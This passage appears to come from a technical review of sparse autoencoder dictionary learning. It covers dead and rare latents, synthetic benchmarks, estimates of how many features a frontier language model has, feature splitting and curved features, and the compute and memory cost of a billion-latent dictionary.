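Training adjusts a latent only on tokens where it fires. Where the ReLU gives zero, a small change in the latent's weights usually leaves the output at zero, so the loss provides no gradient for adjusting them. If the weights drift until the latent fires on no token, the ordinary loss cannot make it fire again. The L1 penalty contributes to this drift by pushing a latent's value down whenever the latent fires without improving the reconstruction.

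A latent that has correctly learned a very rare feature is trained almost as little as a dead one. Between occurrences of the feature, which may be hundreds of millions of tokens apart, the latent receives no updates, so it stays fixed while the rest of the dictionary keeps changing.

Most latents that rarely fire may not be of this useful kind. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret them. Nearly all of them had almost the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Removing the group hardly affected the reconstruction. A second dictionary, trained from a different random start, had a group with the same encoder direction as the first. Agreement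 between training runs therefore doesn't prove that a latent corresponds to a meaningful feature.

A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these latents were slowly dying. The less often a latent fires, the fewer updates it gets, so going from firing very rarely to never firing could take an enormous number of steps. If so, the latents should have fired less and less often, but Nanda saw them begin to fire more often late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens. Whatever the cause, a large number of rarely firing latents is not evidence that a dictionary has captured many rare features.

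### Reviving dead latents

Dead latents waste computing power. The simplest of several remedies is resampling, which gives inactive latents new starting weights partway through training. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda resampled all latents that had fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. He noted that this stopped his dictionary from learning truly rare features, because it would erase a latent that correctly represented such a feature along with the useless latents.

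OpenAI's method adds an auxiliary loss. On each batch, it uses the most promising dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents missed, and updates them according to how accurate that reconstruction is. OpenAI also initializes each latent's encoder vector as a copy of its decoder direction. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With both measures, only 7% were dead in the dictionary of 16 million latents.

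Conerly and colleagues apply a small penalty to latents that don't fire, in proportion to how far they are below their firing threshold, so training can still adjust them. They also initialize the offsets so that each latent fires on a share of tokens equal to 10,000 divided by the number of latents, or about one token in 3,400 for a dictionary of 34 million latents. They present both techniques as helpful but had not tested every choice separately.

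None of these methods prioritizes rare features. The auxiliary loss trains revived latents on the part of the activation that the live latents fail to reconstruct. This remainder includes every feature the live latents have missed, but it also includes imperfectly reconstructed details of common concepts. A latent that represents one of those details is useful on far more tokens than one that represents a rare feature, so rare features face the same competition for latents in the remainder as in the full activation.

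The penalty on silence could even work against rare features. If a latent should fire only once in 100 million tokens, the penalty pushes it to fire on all the others too. The push is tiny, but so is the total benefit from a feature this rare, so the latent might end up firing on some unrelated text as well. A latent that starts out firing on one token in 3,400 must also become about 30,000 times more selective before it responds only to such a feature.

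Settling the question would require finding out which concepts the revived latents respond to and how often those concepts occur. Reports on these methods mostly give the number of latents that survive, but most latents can survive even in a dictionary that has learned little. When Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with decoder directions fixed at random values, only about 0.5% of the latents were dead, compared with 0.1% under normal training.

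Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found latents in their artificial benchmark that looked dead but occasionally fired. Even the rarest feature in the benchmark occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so a latent that fires far less often than that cannot be a good detector of any single feature. They take these latents as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. Firing frequency alone would not support this conclusion in a language model, where some features really are that rare.

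### Tests where the features are known

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial features that differed widely in frequency. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, but all four missed the rare ones. One of the three weaker types, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. It recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the other two, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

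All four types nevertheless explained about 71% of the variance. This figure depends little on whether a dictionary finds the rare features, because Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Since the features have similar strengths, a dictionary could miss the rarest 57% and lose only a little over 1% of the variance. Most of the variance that TopK failed to explain must have come from errors in reconstructing the features it had found.

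Even when all features were equally common, the three weak types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents per token leaves it fewer ways to rebuild the activation from the wrong directions.

*SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is closer to language in some respects. Certain features tend to occur together, and many belong to a hierarchy in which a specific feature, such as golden retriever, can be active only if a broader one, such as dog, is also active. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features and treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored the detectors by F1, which is 1 if a latent fires exactly when its feature is present and falls with both misses and false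 alarms.

The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a simple detector directly on the activations for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels that were not available to the autoencoders. These detectors averaged 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features almost perfectly, but the dictionaries failed to isolate it. The types ranked very differently on reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering features because it exploited chance overlaps between directions.

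Which type recovers the most features may depend on details of training. Korznikov and colleagues used SynthSAEBench to test the four types from their own experiment, with their own settings. Plain TopK came first and Matryoshka last, scored by the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents. The only conclusions both studies support are that no type recovered all the features and that good reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery.

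### Good scores from random directions

Real language models have no list of true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, starting from random values and restricting what training could change. They froze the decoder directions in one variant and the encoder vectors in another. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

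They then compared the variants with normally trained dictionaries. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a label such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about, say, Paris, while leaving others intact. With about 160 latents active per token, BatchTopK dictionaries had these average scores:

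| Training | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An automated test measured whether a short description of a latent predicts where it fires. Normal training scored 0.90, and the variant with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of 73,728 random directions comes within 0.8 of a given feature. The variant's latents could therefore score well without lining up with the model's features, unless those features lie in a much smaller part of the space.

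Normal training still did better overall. The tests covered two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three random starts each. Normal training's advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

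For rare features, the experiment matters mostly because it weakens the evidence from dictionaries trained on real models, whose good scores might otherwise offset the failures on artificial data. The scores hardly fall when the decoder directions stay close to random. The probing tasks also concern common concepts such as professions, languages and news topics, so a dictionary could do well on all of them without a latent for anything rare.

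Frozen variants of TopK also scored close to the normally trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simple set-up. The scores are too weak to support that conclusion, because if they are nearly the same for learned and random directions, they can't be used to tell whether TopK recovered the model's features.

### How far artificial data can stand for a language model

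Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions, which is true by design in the artificial data, so a type of autoencoder that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only be harder.

Artificial data can also be harder than real data in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. With 20 features active at once, their combined interference with any one feature is about 45% of that feature's strength. The same estimate gives 21% for SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active features. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, it would be 26% if 160 features of equal strength were active. Some of the failures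 in the 100-dimensional test may therefore come from interference that is less severe in language models.

The artificial tests also don't include features nearly as rare as the rarest ones that cause concern. The rarest feature in the data of Korznikov and colleagues occurs about once in 316,000 samples, whereas the features in the examples above occur once in 100 million or a billion tokens.

Rare features are about as strong as common ones in both sets of artificial data, but a language model might represent a rare concept only faintly because it had few chances to learn it. Since the saving depends on the square of $a - \lambda/2$, even a modest drop in strength would mean the concept has to appear more often to get a latent, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ would never get one. Other rare concepts could have unusually strong features, perhaps because they greatly change the model's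 predictions, and these would be easier to find than the artificial tests suggest.

The artificial tests are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number. They show that training can favour common features even when every feature is a clean direction of ordinary strength, and that a dictionary can miss most of the rare features and still reconstruct its input almost as well. How many rare features a dictionary misses in a real model depends on quantities that the designers of artificial data have to guess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how strongly features in a language model are correlated, how deep their hierarchies go, or how many there are.

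## How many features a frontier model might have

The second premise is that a frontier model has far more features than those common enough to get a latent. Estimates tend to be a billion or more, roughly a hundred times the number of alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary. Nobody has counted the features, so researchers have estimated their number from what a model seems to know, how the threshold frequency falls, and how many directions fit into a space. Each method depends on a guess, and some researchers doubt that there is a fixed number.

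### Counting what the model knows

The best-known estimate comes from *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, a short note that Olah published in July 2024. He started from the largest Claude dictionary, which by his count had 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and where its streets intersect, and Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. He concluded that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, which would be 1.3 billion, and probably more.

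A similar argument applies to people. Claude can describe who Chris Olah is, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. Memorised text could also add many features, since a model that can recite a passage might have features that are active only at particular points in it. These features could be extremely rare.

Olah called the unseen features a kind of dark matter, in the original astronomical sense of matter that people can detect only through its influence. He compared dictionaries to telescopes, which show the brightest stars first and fainter ones as they improve. Without a breakthrough, he thought, it may be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level, although a far more efficient kind of dictionary learning might change that. He also thought that rare features could be the vast majority but would matter less because they are uncommon. People who worry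 about a rare dangerous concept would dispute that last point. (Other researchers use "dark matter" for reconstruction error, which is a different thing.)

The note belongs to a collection of informal updates, and its estimate assumes that other features divide into narrower ones as San Francisco does. Large places contain many smaller ones, but it is less clear what the hundred narrower versions of sarcasm or a closing bracket would be. If only a tenth of the 13 million features had a hundred narrower ones each, the total would be about 140 million.

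The number of features a model uses to represent its knowledge is also uncertain. A model that answers questions about a million places need not have a million features for them, because it could combine a smaller number. When a text mentions a café in the Mission District, the activation might contain one direction for cafés, another for the district and a third for the café's name, and later layers could retrieve the opening hours from that combination. Two thousand features, one for each of a thousand kinds of business and a thousand neighbourhoods, could represent a million combinations.

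In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He introduces the figure with "we believe" and gives no calculation. He heads the company where Olah and Templeton's team did their work, so the figure probably reflects the same evidence. He compares it with the "over 30 million features" found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a count that appears to include the dead latents in the largest dictionary. His claim is bolder than Olah's in that it covers even small models, whereas Olah was writing about a medium-sized commercial model.

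### Extrapolating the threshold

Templeton and colleagues extrapolated the rule from the threshold experiment. By that rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion alive latents. The billion is a round number chosen as an example, so its match with Olah's figure doesn't independently support that figure.

The rule gives the dictionary size needed to reach a certain frequency. To turn it into a count of features, one also has to know how rare the model's rarest features are. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and suppose it forms a feature for a concept only after seeing it a certain number of times. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and the most common feature is present on nearly every token, the number of features depends on the number of mentions as follows:

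| Mentions needed to form a feature | Frequency of the rarest feature | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | once in a billion tokens | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | once in 10 billion tokens | 10 billion |
| 100 | once in 100 billion tokens | 100 billion |

These numbers are illustrative. The number of mentions a model needs surely varies with the concept, and a larger model probably needs fewer. The table shows that the threshold experiment alone does little to narrow the estimate, since one unknown quantity changes it by a factor of a hundred.

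### How many directions fit

Superposition allows a model to have more features than dimensions, so one might hope to estimate their number from the room available. In an appendix to *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate how crowded a space becomes as features are added. They take each direction's overlap with its closest neighbour, measured by cosine similarity without regard to sign, and average this over all the directions. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the average is about

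$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

The approximation printed in the appendix omits the factor of 2, but the appendix's figures match the version that includes it. Placing the directions carefully instead of at random would hardly reduce the overlap at realistic sizes.

The overlap between features depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so adding more raises it slowly. With a billion features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, each would overlap with its closest neighbor by about 0.13 on average. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, this average would stay below 0.1 even with 10 trillion features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a billion as a reasonable baseline to check that their small benchmark was about as crowded as a real model. Their calculation shows that a billion features would fit in Gemma-2-2B, but it isn't evidence that the model has that many.

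The estimate depends heavily on how much overlap the model can tolerate. Solving the formula for the number of features gives Gemma-2-2B room for about 100,000 features at an average closest overlap of 0.1, about 180 billion at 0.15, and about $10^{20}$ at 0.2. Nobody knows the tolerable overlap well enough to choose between these estimates.

Geometry limits how many features can be active at once. Suppose the model treats a feature as present when the activation extends along its direction by more than half the feature's usual strength. If $K$ other features are active at equal strength in a $D$-dimensional activation, their combined interference is typically $\sqrt{K/D}$ of that strength. All $N$ absent features then stay below the halfway mark only if $K$ is less than roughly $D/(8 \ln N)$. For Gemma-2-2B, the limit is about 21 active features if the model has a million in total and 14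 if it has a billion, so a thousandfold increase in the total lowers the limit by only a third. These limits are only rough, because real features differ in strength and a model can work despite some errors.

A model also needs parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute its features. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, so a billion features would leave fewer than three for each. It could have that many features only if they shared most of their parameters. For example, the direction for a particular street might be largely a sum of the directions for streets in general, for the city and for the name. People could then disagree about whether the street has its own feature, and the total count depends heavily on the answer.

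### One San Francisco or eleven

Feature splitting also makes it hard to count a model's features from a dictionary's latents. Of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, the smallest has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each covering a narrower part of the topic. All three were trained on the same model, so the model's number of San Francisco features can't have changed.

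The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes. The smallest dictionary has no corresponding latents, and even its closest ones seem unrelated. The earthquake latents cover a concept the smallest dictionary missed, whereas the eleven San Francisco latents divide up one it already had. The earthquake latents therefore count in favour of the second premise, which would be doubtful if larger dictionaries only split the same concepts more finely.

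Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tried to separate the two kinds of growth. They trained eight dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They then inserted single latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

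Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they compared a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) were novel. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, reconstruction error is higher than at other times by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

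The shortcut can misclassify a mixture of existing latents as novel. An equal mixture of three latents at right angles to one another has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of them. However, inserting latents from below the cutoff tended to improve the reconstruction, whereas inserting a mere mixture should have made it worse. At each of the four steps from 768 to 12,288 latents, Leask and colleagues found both novel latents and ones that replaced existing latents with more specialised versions. Splitting therefore explains only some of the added latents, at least in small dictionaries.

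### Mixtures and atoms

Interpretability researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's canonical units. Leask and colleagues define these as a unique and complete set of atomic units, which can't be broken down into smaller ones. The novel latents are evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latents of the first.

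This is doubtful because the sparsity penalty favours latents that mix features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can instead give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is just as accurate and its activations are sparser, but it has no latent for blue.

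Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of all 49,152 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the units, a language model could pick the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The units also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

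However, the units accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest could be noise or whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. The experiment covers one dictionary for a small model, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

If many latents are mixtures of features, the number of useful latents could keep growing long after a dictionary has found all the underlying features. A dictionary with no latent for a San Francisco café, for example, might already have the features that combine to represent it. This would weaken the second premise, because the model could represent a billion things with far fewer underlying features.

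Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that a model builds each activation from at most $K$ features in a fixed set, and that these features are distinct enough that the activation determines which ones are present. They prove that this set is essentially the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ features each, and a dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least $2K$ on some activations.

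The proof requires features to combine freely at different strengths, which the coloured shapes do not. One latent can reproduce every blue square exactly if blue and square always appear at the same strengths. But if blue can be faint while square is strong, no single direction fits every case, and exact reconstruction needs separate latents. A real dictionary only approximates activations, so one combined latent may still be good enough for a common pair.

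The theory predicts that as dictionaries grow, they should keep the most common features and add progressively rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

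The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary, alongside the narrower ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied three hierarchies, of word prefixes, places and species. Coverage at every level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, and in some cases a broad feature faded at medium sizes and then returned. If the theory is right, the single San Francisco latent might reappear in a dictionary larger than any trained on Claude.

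These results are evidence against the idea that each larger dictionary simply divides up the same material differently. They don't prove that the persistent features are atoms, because a very common mixture could persist too, and 30% of the features did not persist. The theory implies that there is a definite number of features, but not what that number is. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call it unknown and likely very large. If they are right, the second premise is a factual claim about how many atoms a model has, and every atom without a latent is a real omission from the dictionary.

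### Curved features

Both sides of that dispute treat a feature as a single direction, but some concepts seem to be laid out in a shape. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, with Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday. Olah pointed out in another note from July 2024 that such a circle amounts to infinitely many one-dimensional features, one for each point, none more fundamental than the others. If "midnight on Tuesday" has its own point between Tuesday and Wednesday, counting seven features would miss it. One could also count the circle as a single feature, or count the two dimensions that contain it.

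In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such shapes, called manifolds, in Llama-3.1-8B. They found curved arrangements for days, colours, temperatures and other concepts. Gradually moving an activation from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

They then examined how five types of dictionary, trained on 500 million tokens, represent these shapes. Although a few latents could in principle span the dimensions that a curve occupies, the dictionaries needed far more than that to reconstruct it, and many of the latents were partly redundant. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. Such a dictionary can represent 1987 without a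 latent for 1987, but it has many latents for what is arguably one concept, so counting latents can overstate the number of concepts found.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether curved features could use up most of a dictionary. They first trained small dictionaries on points around a circle. Four latents were enough to cover it, but adding more kept lowering the loss because each latent could specialise in a shorter arc, which is called tiling. A circle could use dozens of latents this way, and higher-dimensional spheres at least 10,000. If giving more latents to a common concept keeps slightly reducing the loss, rare concepts may be represented only in larger dictionaries.

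To see when that happens, they assumed that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall faster, and a smaller $\beta$ means that a feature can absorb more latents before they stop paying off. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

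$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would capture only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature could absorb latents like this, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine whether real dictionaries behave this way. Their strongest evidence against it comes from a more realistic version of the spheres, in which the strength of the feature varied, so that the points filled a thick shell instead of a thin surface. The dictionaries then stopped benefiting from more latents at about two per dimension. They also checked dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B for latents with nearly identical directions, which dense tiling should produce. If 24 latents are spread evenly around a circle, each has a similarity of 0.97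 with its neighbours. In some dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents were that close to another one, and in the dictionary they examined in detail, those neighbours were dead.

The value of $\alpha$ is also unclear. In two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the latents' firing frequency scaled as rank to the power −0.74 and −0.57, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and favour the harmless case. Neither reading is secure, because the slopes cover only ranks 100 to 10,000 and describe latents, whose frequencies may differ from those of the underlying features.

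The threshold experiment on Claude can't tell us whether a dictionary uses its latents mostly on new features or mostly on tiling either. Under the formulas of Michaud and colleagues, the threshold frequency falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless case and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when tiling dominates. The first is close to $1/N$ if $\alpha$ is near zero, as under Zipf's law, and the second is close to $1/N$ if $\beta$ is 0.05. The observed $1/N$ rule therefore fits both cases.

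Suppose again that the most common feature is present on nearly every token. About a billion features would then occur at least once in a billion tokens under Zipf's law, but only about a million would with $\alpha = 0.5$. Capturing the rarest of that million could still take a dictionary of about a billion latents, because most of the latents would go to common concepts. So a model could have fewer features than the largest Claude dictionary has alive latents, and the dictionary could still miss many of them.

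## What a dictionary of a billion latents would cost

By the one-over-$N$ rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Training one for a single layer by the simplest method would take about $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, more than twice what Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3.1 model. Some designs need less compute, but researchers have mostly tested how well they reconstruct activations, which is a poor predictor of whether they find rare concepts.

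### The cost formula

Almost all the work in training a sparse autoencoder is matrix multiplication. If activations have $d$ entries and the dictionary has $N$ latents, the encoder has $dN$ weights. Applying them to one token takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, or $2dN$ operations. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, list six computations of about this size in each training step. Two run the encoder and the decoder, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. Over $T$ training tokens, the total is

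$$C \approx 12\,d\,N\,T$$

How many tokens are needed depends on the rarest concept the dictionary should cover. Suppose that concept occurs once in $N$ tokens, as the rule implies, and that a latent must see its concept $s$ times to learn it. Training then takes $sN$ tokens, so

$$C \approx 12\,d\,s\,N^2$$

Training a dictionary with ten times as many latents would take a hundred times as much compute, because each token would need ten times as much computation and the rarest concepts would need ten times as much text to appear the same number of times.

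### The bill for one layer

If each concept must appear a thousand times in the training data, training a dictionary of a billion latents on a layer with 8,192 entries per activation takes a trillion tokens and $12 \times 8{,}192 \times 10^9 \times 10^{12} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

Much of this work is unnecessary, because only a few latents are active on any token. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip the inactive latents in five of the six computations. The encoder's forward pass still has to evaluate every latent to find the active ones. At best, sparse kernels would therefore reduce the total by a factor approaching six, to $1.6 \times 10^{25}$.

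For comparison, Meta reported that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The 70-billion-parameter version has activations of 8,192 entries, as in the example. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| One billion latents, one layer, no shortcuts | $9.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
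| The same with ideal sparse kernels | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

Even with ideal kernels, a dictionary for one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 2.6 times as much as the model. Assuming a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the dictionary would cost about $23 million with the kernels and $137 million without them. Real runs would also lose some time to communication between chips.

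The thousand sightings is the least certain number. OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents had about 2,500 sightings at the threshold. If the number of tokens followed OpenAI's convergence trend for GPT-4, a billion latents would need about 570 billion tokens, or 570 sightings each. That may be too low, because OpenAI lacked the computing power to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence.

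Anthropic's practice suggests an even lower number. In notes from April 2024, Conerly and colleagues give 200,000 steps of up to 4,096 tokens as a reasonable default, and say they had trained dictionaries with several million latents. With four million latents and the default number of steps, a concept at the threshold would appear about 200 times during training. At that rate, training the billion-latent dictionary would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations without shortcuts. But individual latents take much longer to settle than the reconstruction error, so a dictionary trained this briefly might score well and still have unreliable rare latents.

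Dead latents increase the compute needed for training, since the rule counts only live ones. If 65% died, as in the largest Claude dictionary, a billion live latents would require 2.9 billion in total and nearly triple the compute. If only 7% died, as OpenAI achieved, compute would rise by about 8%. OpenAI's auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents adds only about 10% to training compute, so it easily saves more than it uses.

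Producing the activations by running a 70-billion-parameter model over a trillion tokens takes about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than 1% of even the reduced compute estimate for training the dictionary. Saving all the activations to disk at two bytes per number would take 16 petabytes, though, so it might be easier to produce them during training and discard them after use.

### Memory and everyday use

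The encoder and decoder would together have 16.4 trillion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would take 33 terabytes. Training would take more memory, because Adam, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, the weights and averages would take up 197 terabytes, enough to fill about 2,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The encoder also computes a value for every latent before discarding most of the values. For a billion latents, these values take up two gigabytes per token, or 262 terabytes for a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size OpenAI used in most of its experiments. Using a smaller batch or processing the batch in pieces would reduce the memory needed. OpenAI split its largest dictionary into 512 shards, each on a separate chip. With the same number of latents per shard, a billion latents would need about 30,000 shards.

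Using the finished dictionary would also take a lot of compute. Encoding one token takes $2dN$ operations, or 16 trillion, while the 70-billion-parameter model needs only about 140 billion to process it. Checking every token the model reads or writes would therefore take over a hundred times as much compute as running the model. Auditing a limited set of texts would be more feasible.

Templeton and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that a dictionary is trained once and yields millions of features. Finding a relevant feature then typically takes only a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a conventional detector may need a separate set of examples for each concept. They also warn that the number of features would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. A billion latents are too many for people to read, so other models would have to write and check the explanations.

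### What the scaling laws measure

Researchers can plan a large training run using scaling laws, which they derive by measuring how smaller runs improve with size. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such laws. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that training loss falls roughly as a power of the compute used. The optimal numbers of latents and training steps also grow as powers of compute, with latents growing somewhat faster.

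By the cost formula, if every concept must appear the same number of times in the training data, ten times the compute allows 3.2 times as many latents and 3.2 times as many tokens. Under OpenAI's convergence trend for GPT-4, it allows four times as many latents and 2.5 times as many tokens, which is closer to Anthropic's pattern.

Reconstruction improves very slowly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measures the error on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. With $C$ as a fraction of the computing power used to train GPT-4, the best error for a given budget is

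$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Halving the part of the error that depends on computing power would take about 3,800 times as much of it. If the trend held far beyond the range OpenAI tested, a dictionary trained with as much computing power as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15.

OpenAI fitted another formula to dictionaries trained to convergence. With 32 active latents per token, it gives an error of about 0.30 for 16 million latents and 0.25 for a billion, and the error never falls below 0.20 with any number of latents. The lowest possible error is 0.09 in the first formula and at least 0.15 in this one at every level of sparsity tested, so the formulas don't reliably predict how much a much larger dictionary would leave unexplained.

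Error falls similarly slowly on other data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained dictionaries on vectors that represent whole abstracts of scientific papers. The error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.12 to −0.18, so using ten times as many latents cut the error by between a quarter and a third. OpenAI also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding latents reduces the error more slowly for these models.

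These laws are a poor guide to coverage, since a small drop in error could come with a large gain in rare concepts or none. Conerly and colleagues saw cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the error by less than 1%. If a similar share of latents stayed alive in both dictionaries, their thresholds would differ by a factor of two under the one-over-$N$ rule.

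OpenAI considers it arguably unprincipled to choose a dictionary by its reconstruction error for a given compute budget, because researchers want the latents themselves, and adding more latents makes a low error easier to reach. In the extreme case, a dictionary with unlimited latents could use a separate one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model organises its knowledge.

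### All the features in all the layers

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the standard approach is to train a separate dictionary for each layer, which multiplies the compute required by dozens or even hundreds in deep models. Training a dictionary like the example above for each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B would take $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations with ideal kernels, about 200 times as many as training the model itself.

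Templeton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They thought Claude's middle layer probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field must find much more efficient algorithms.

Multiplying by 80 may overstate the problem. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, so a feature computed early may still be present many layers later. Eighty separate dictionaries could find many of the same features. A dictionary for a middle layer could cover much of what the earlier layers computed, though it would miss what later layers add. Templeton and colleagues suspect that some features are also spread over several layers, which would make those features hard to interpret from any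 single layer.

### The dictionaries that exist

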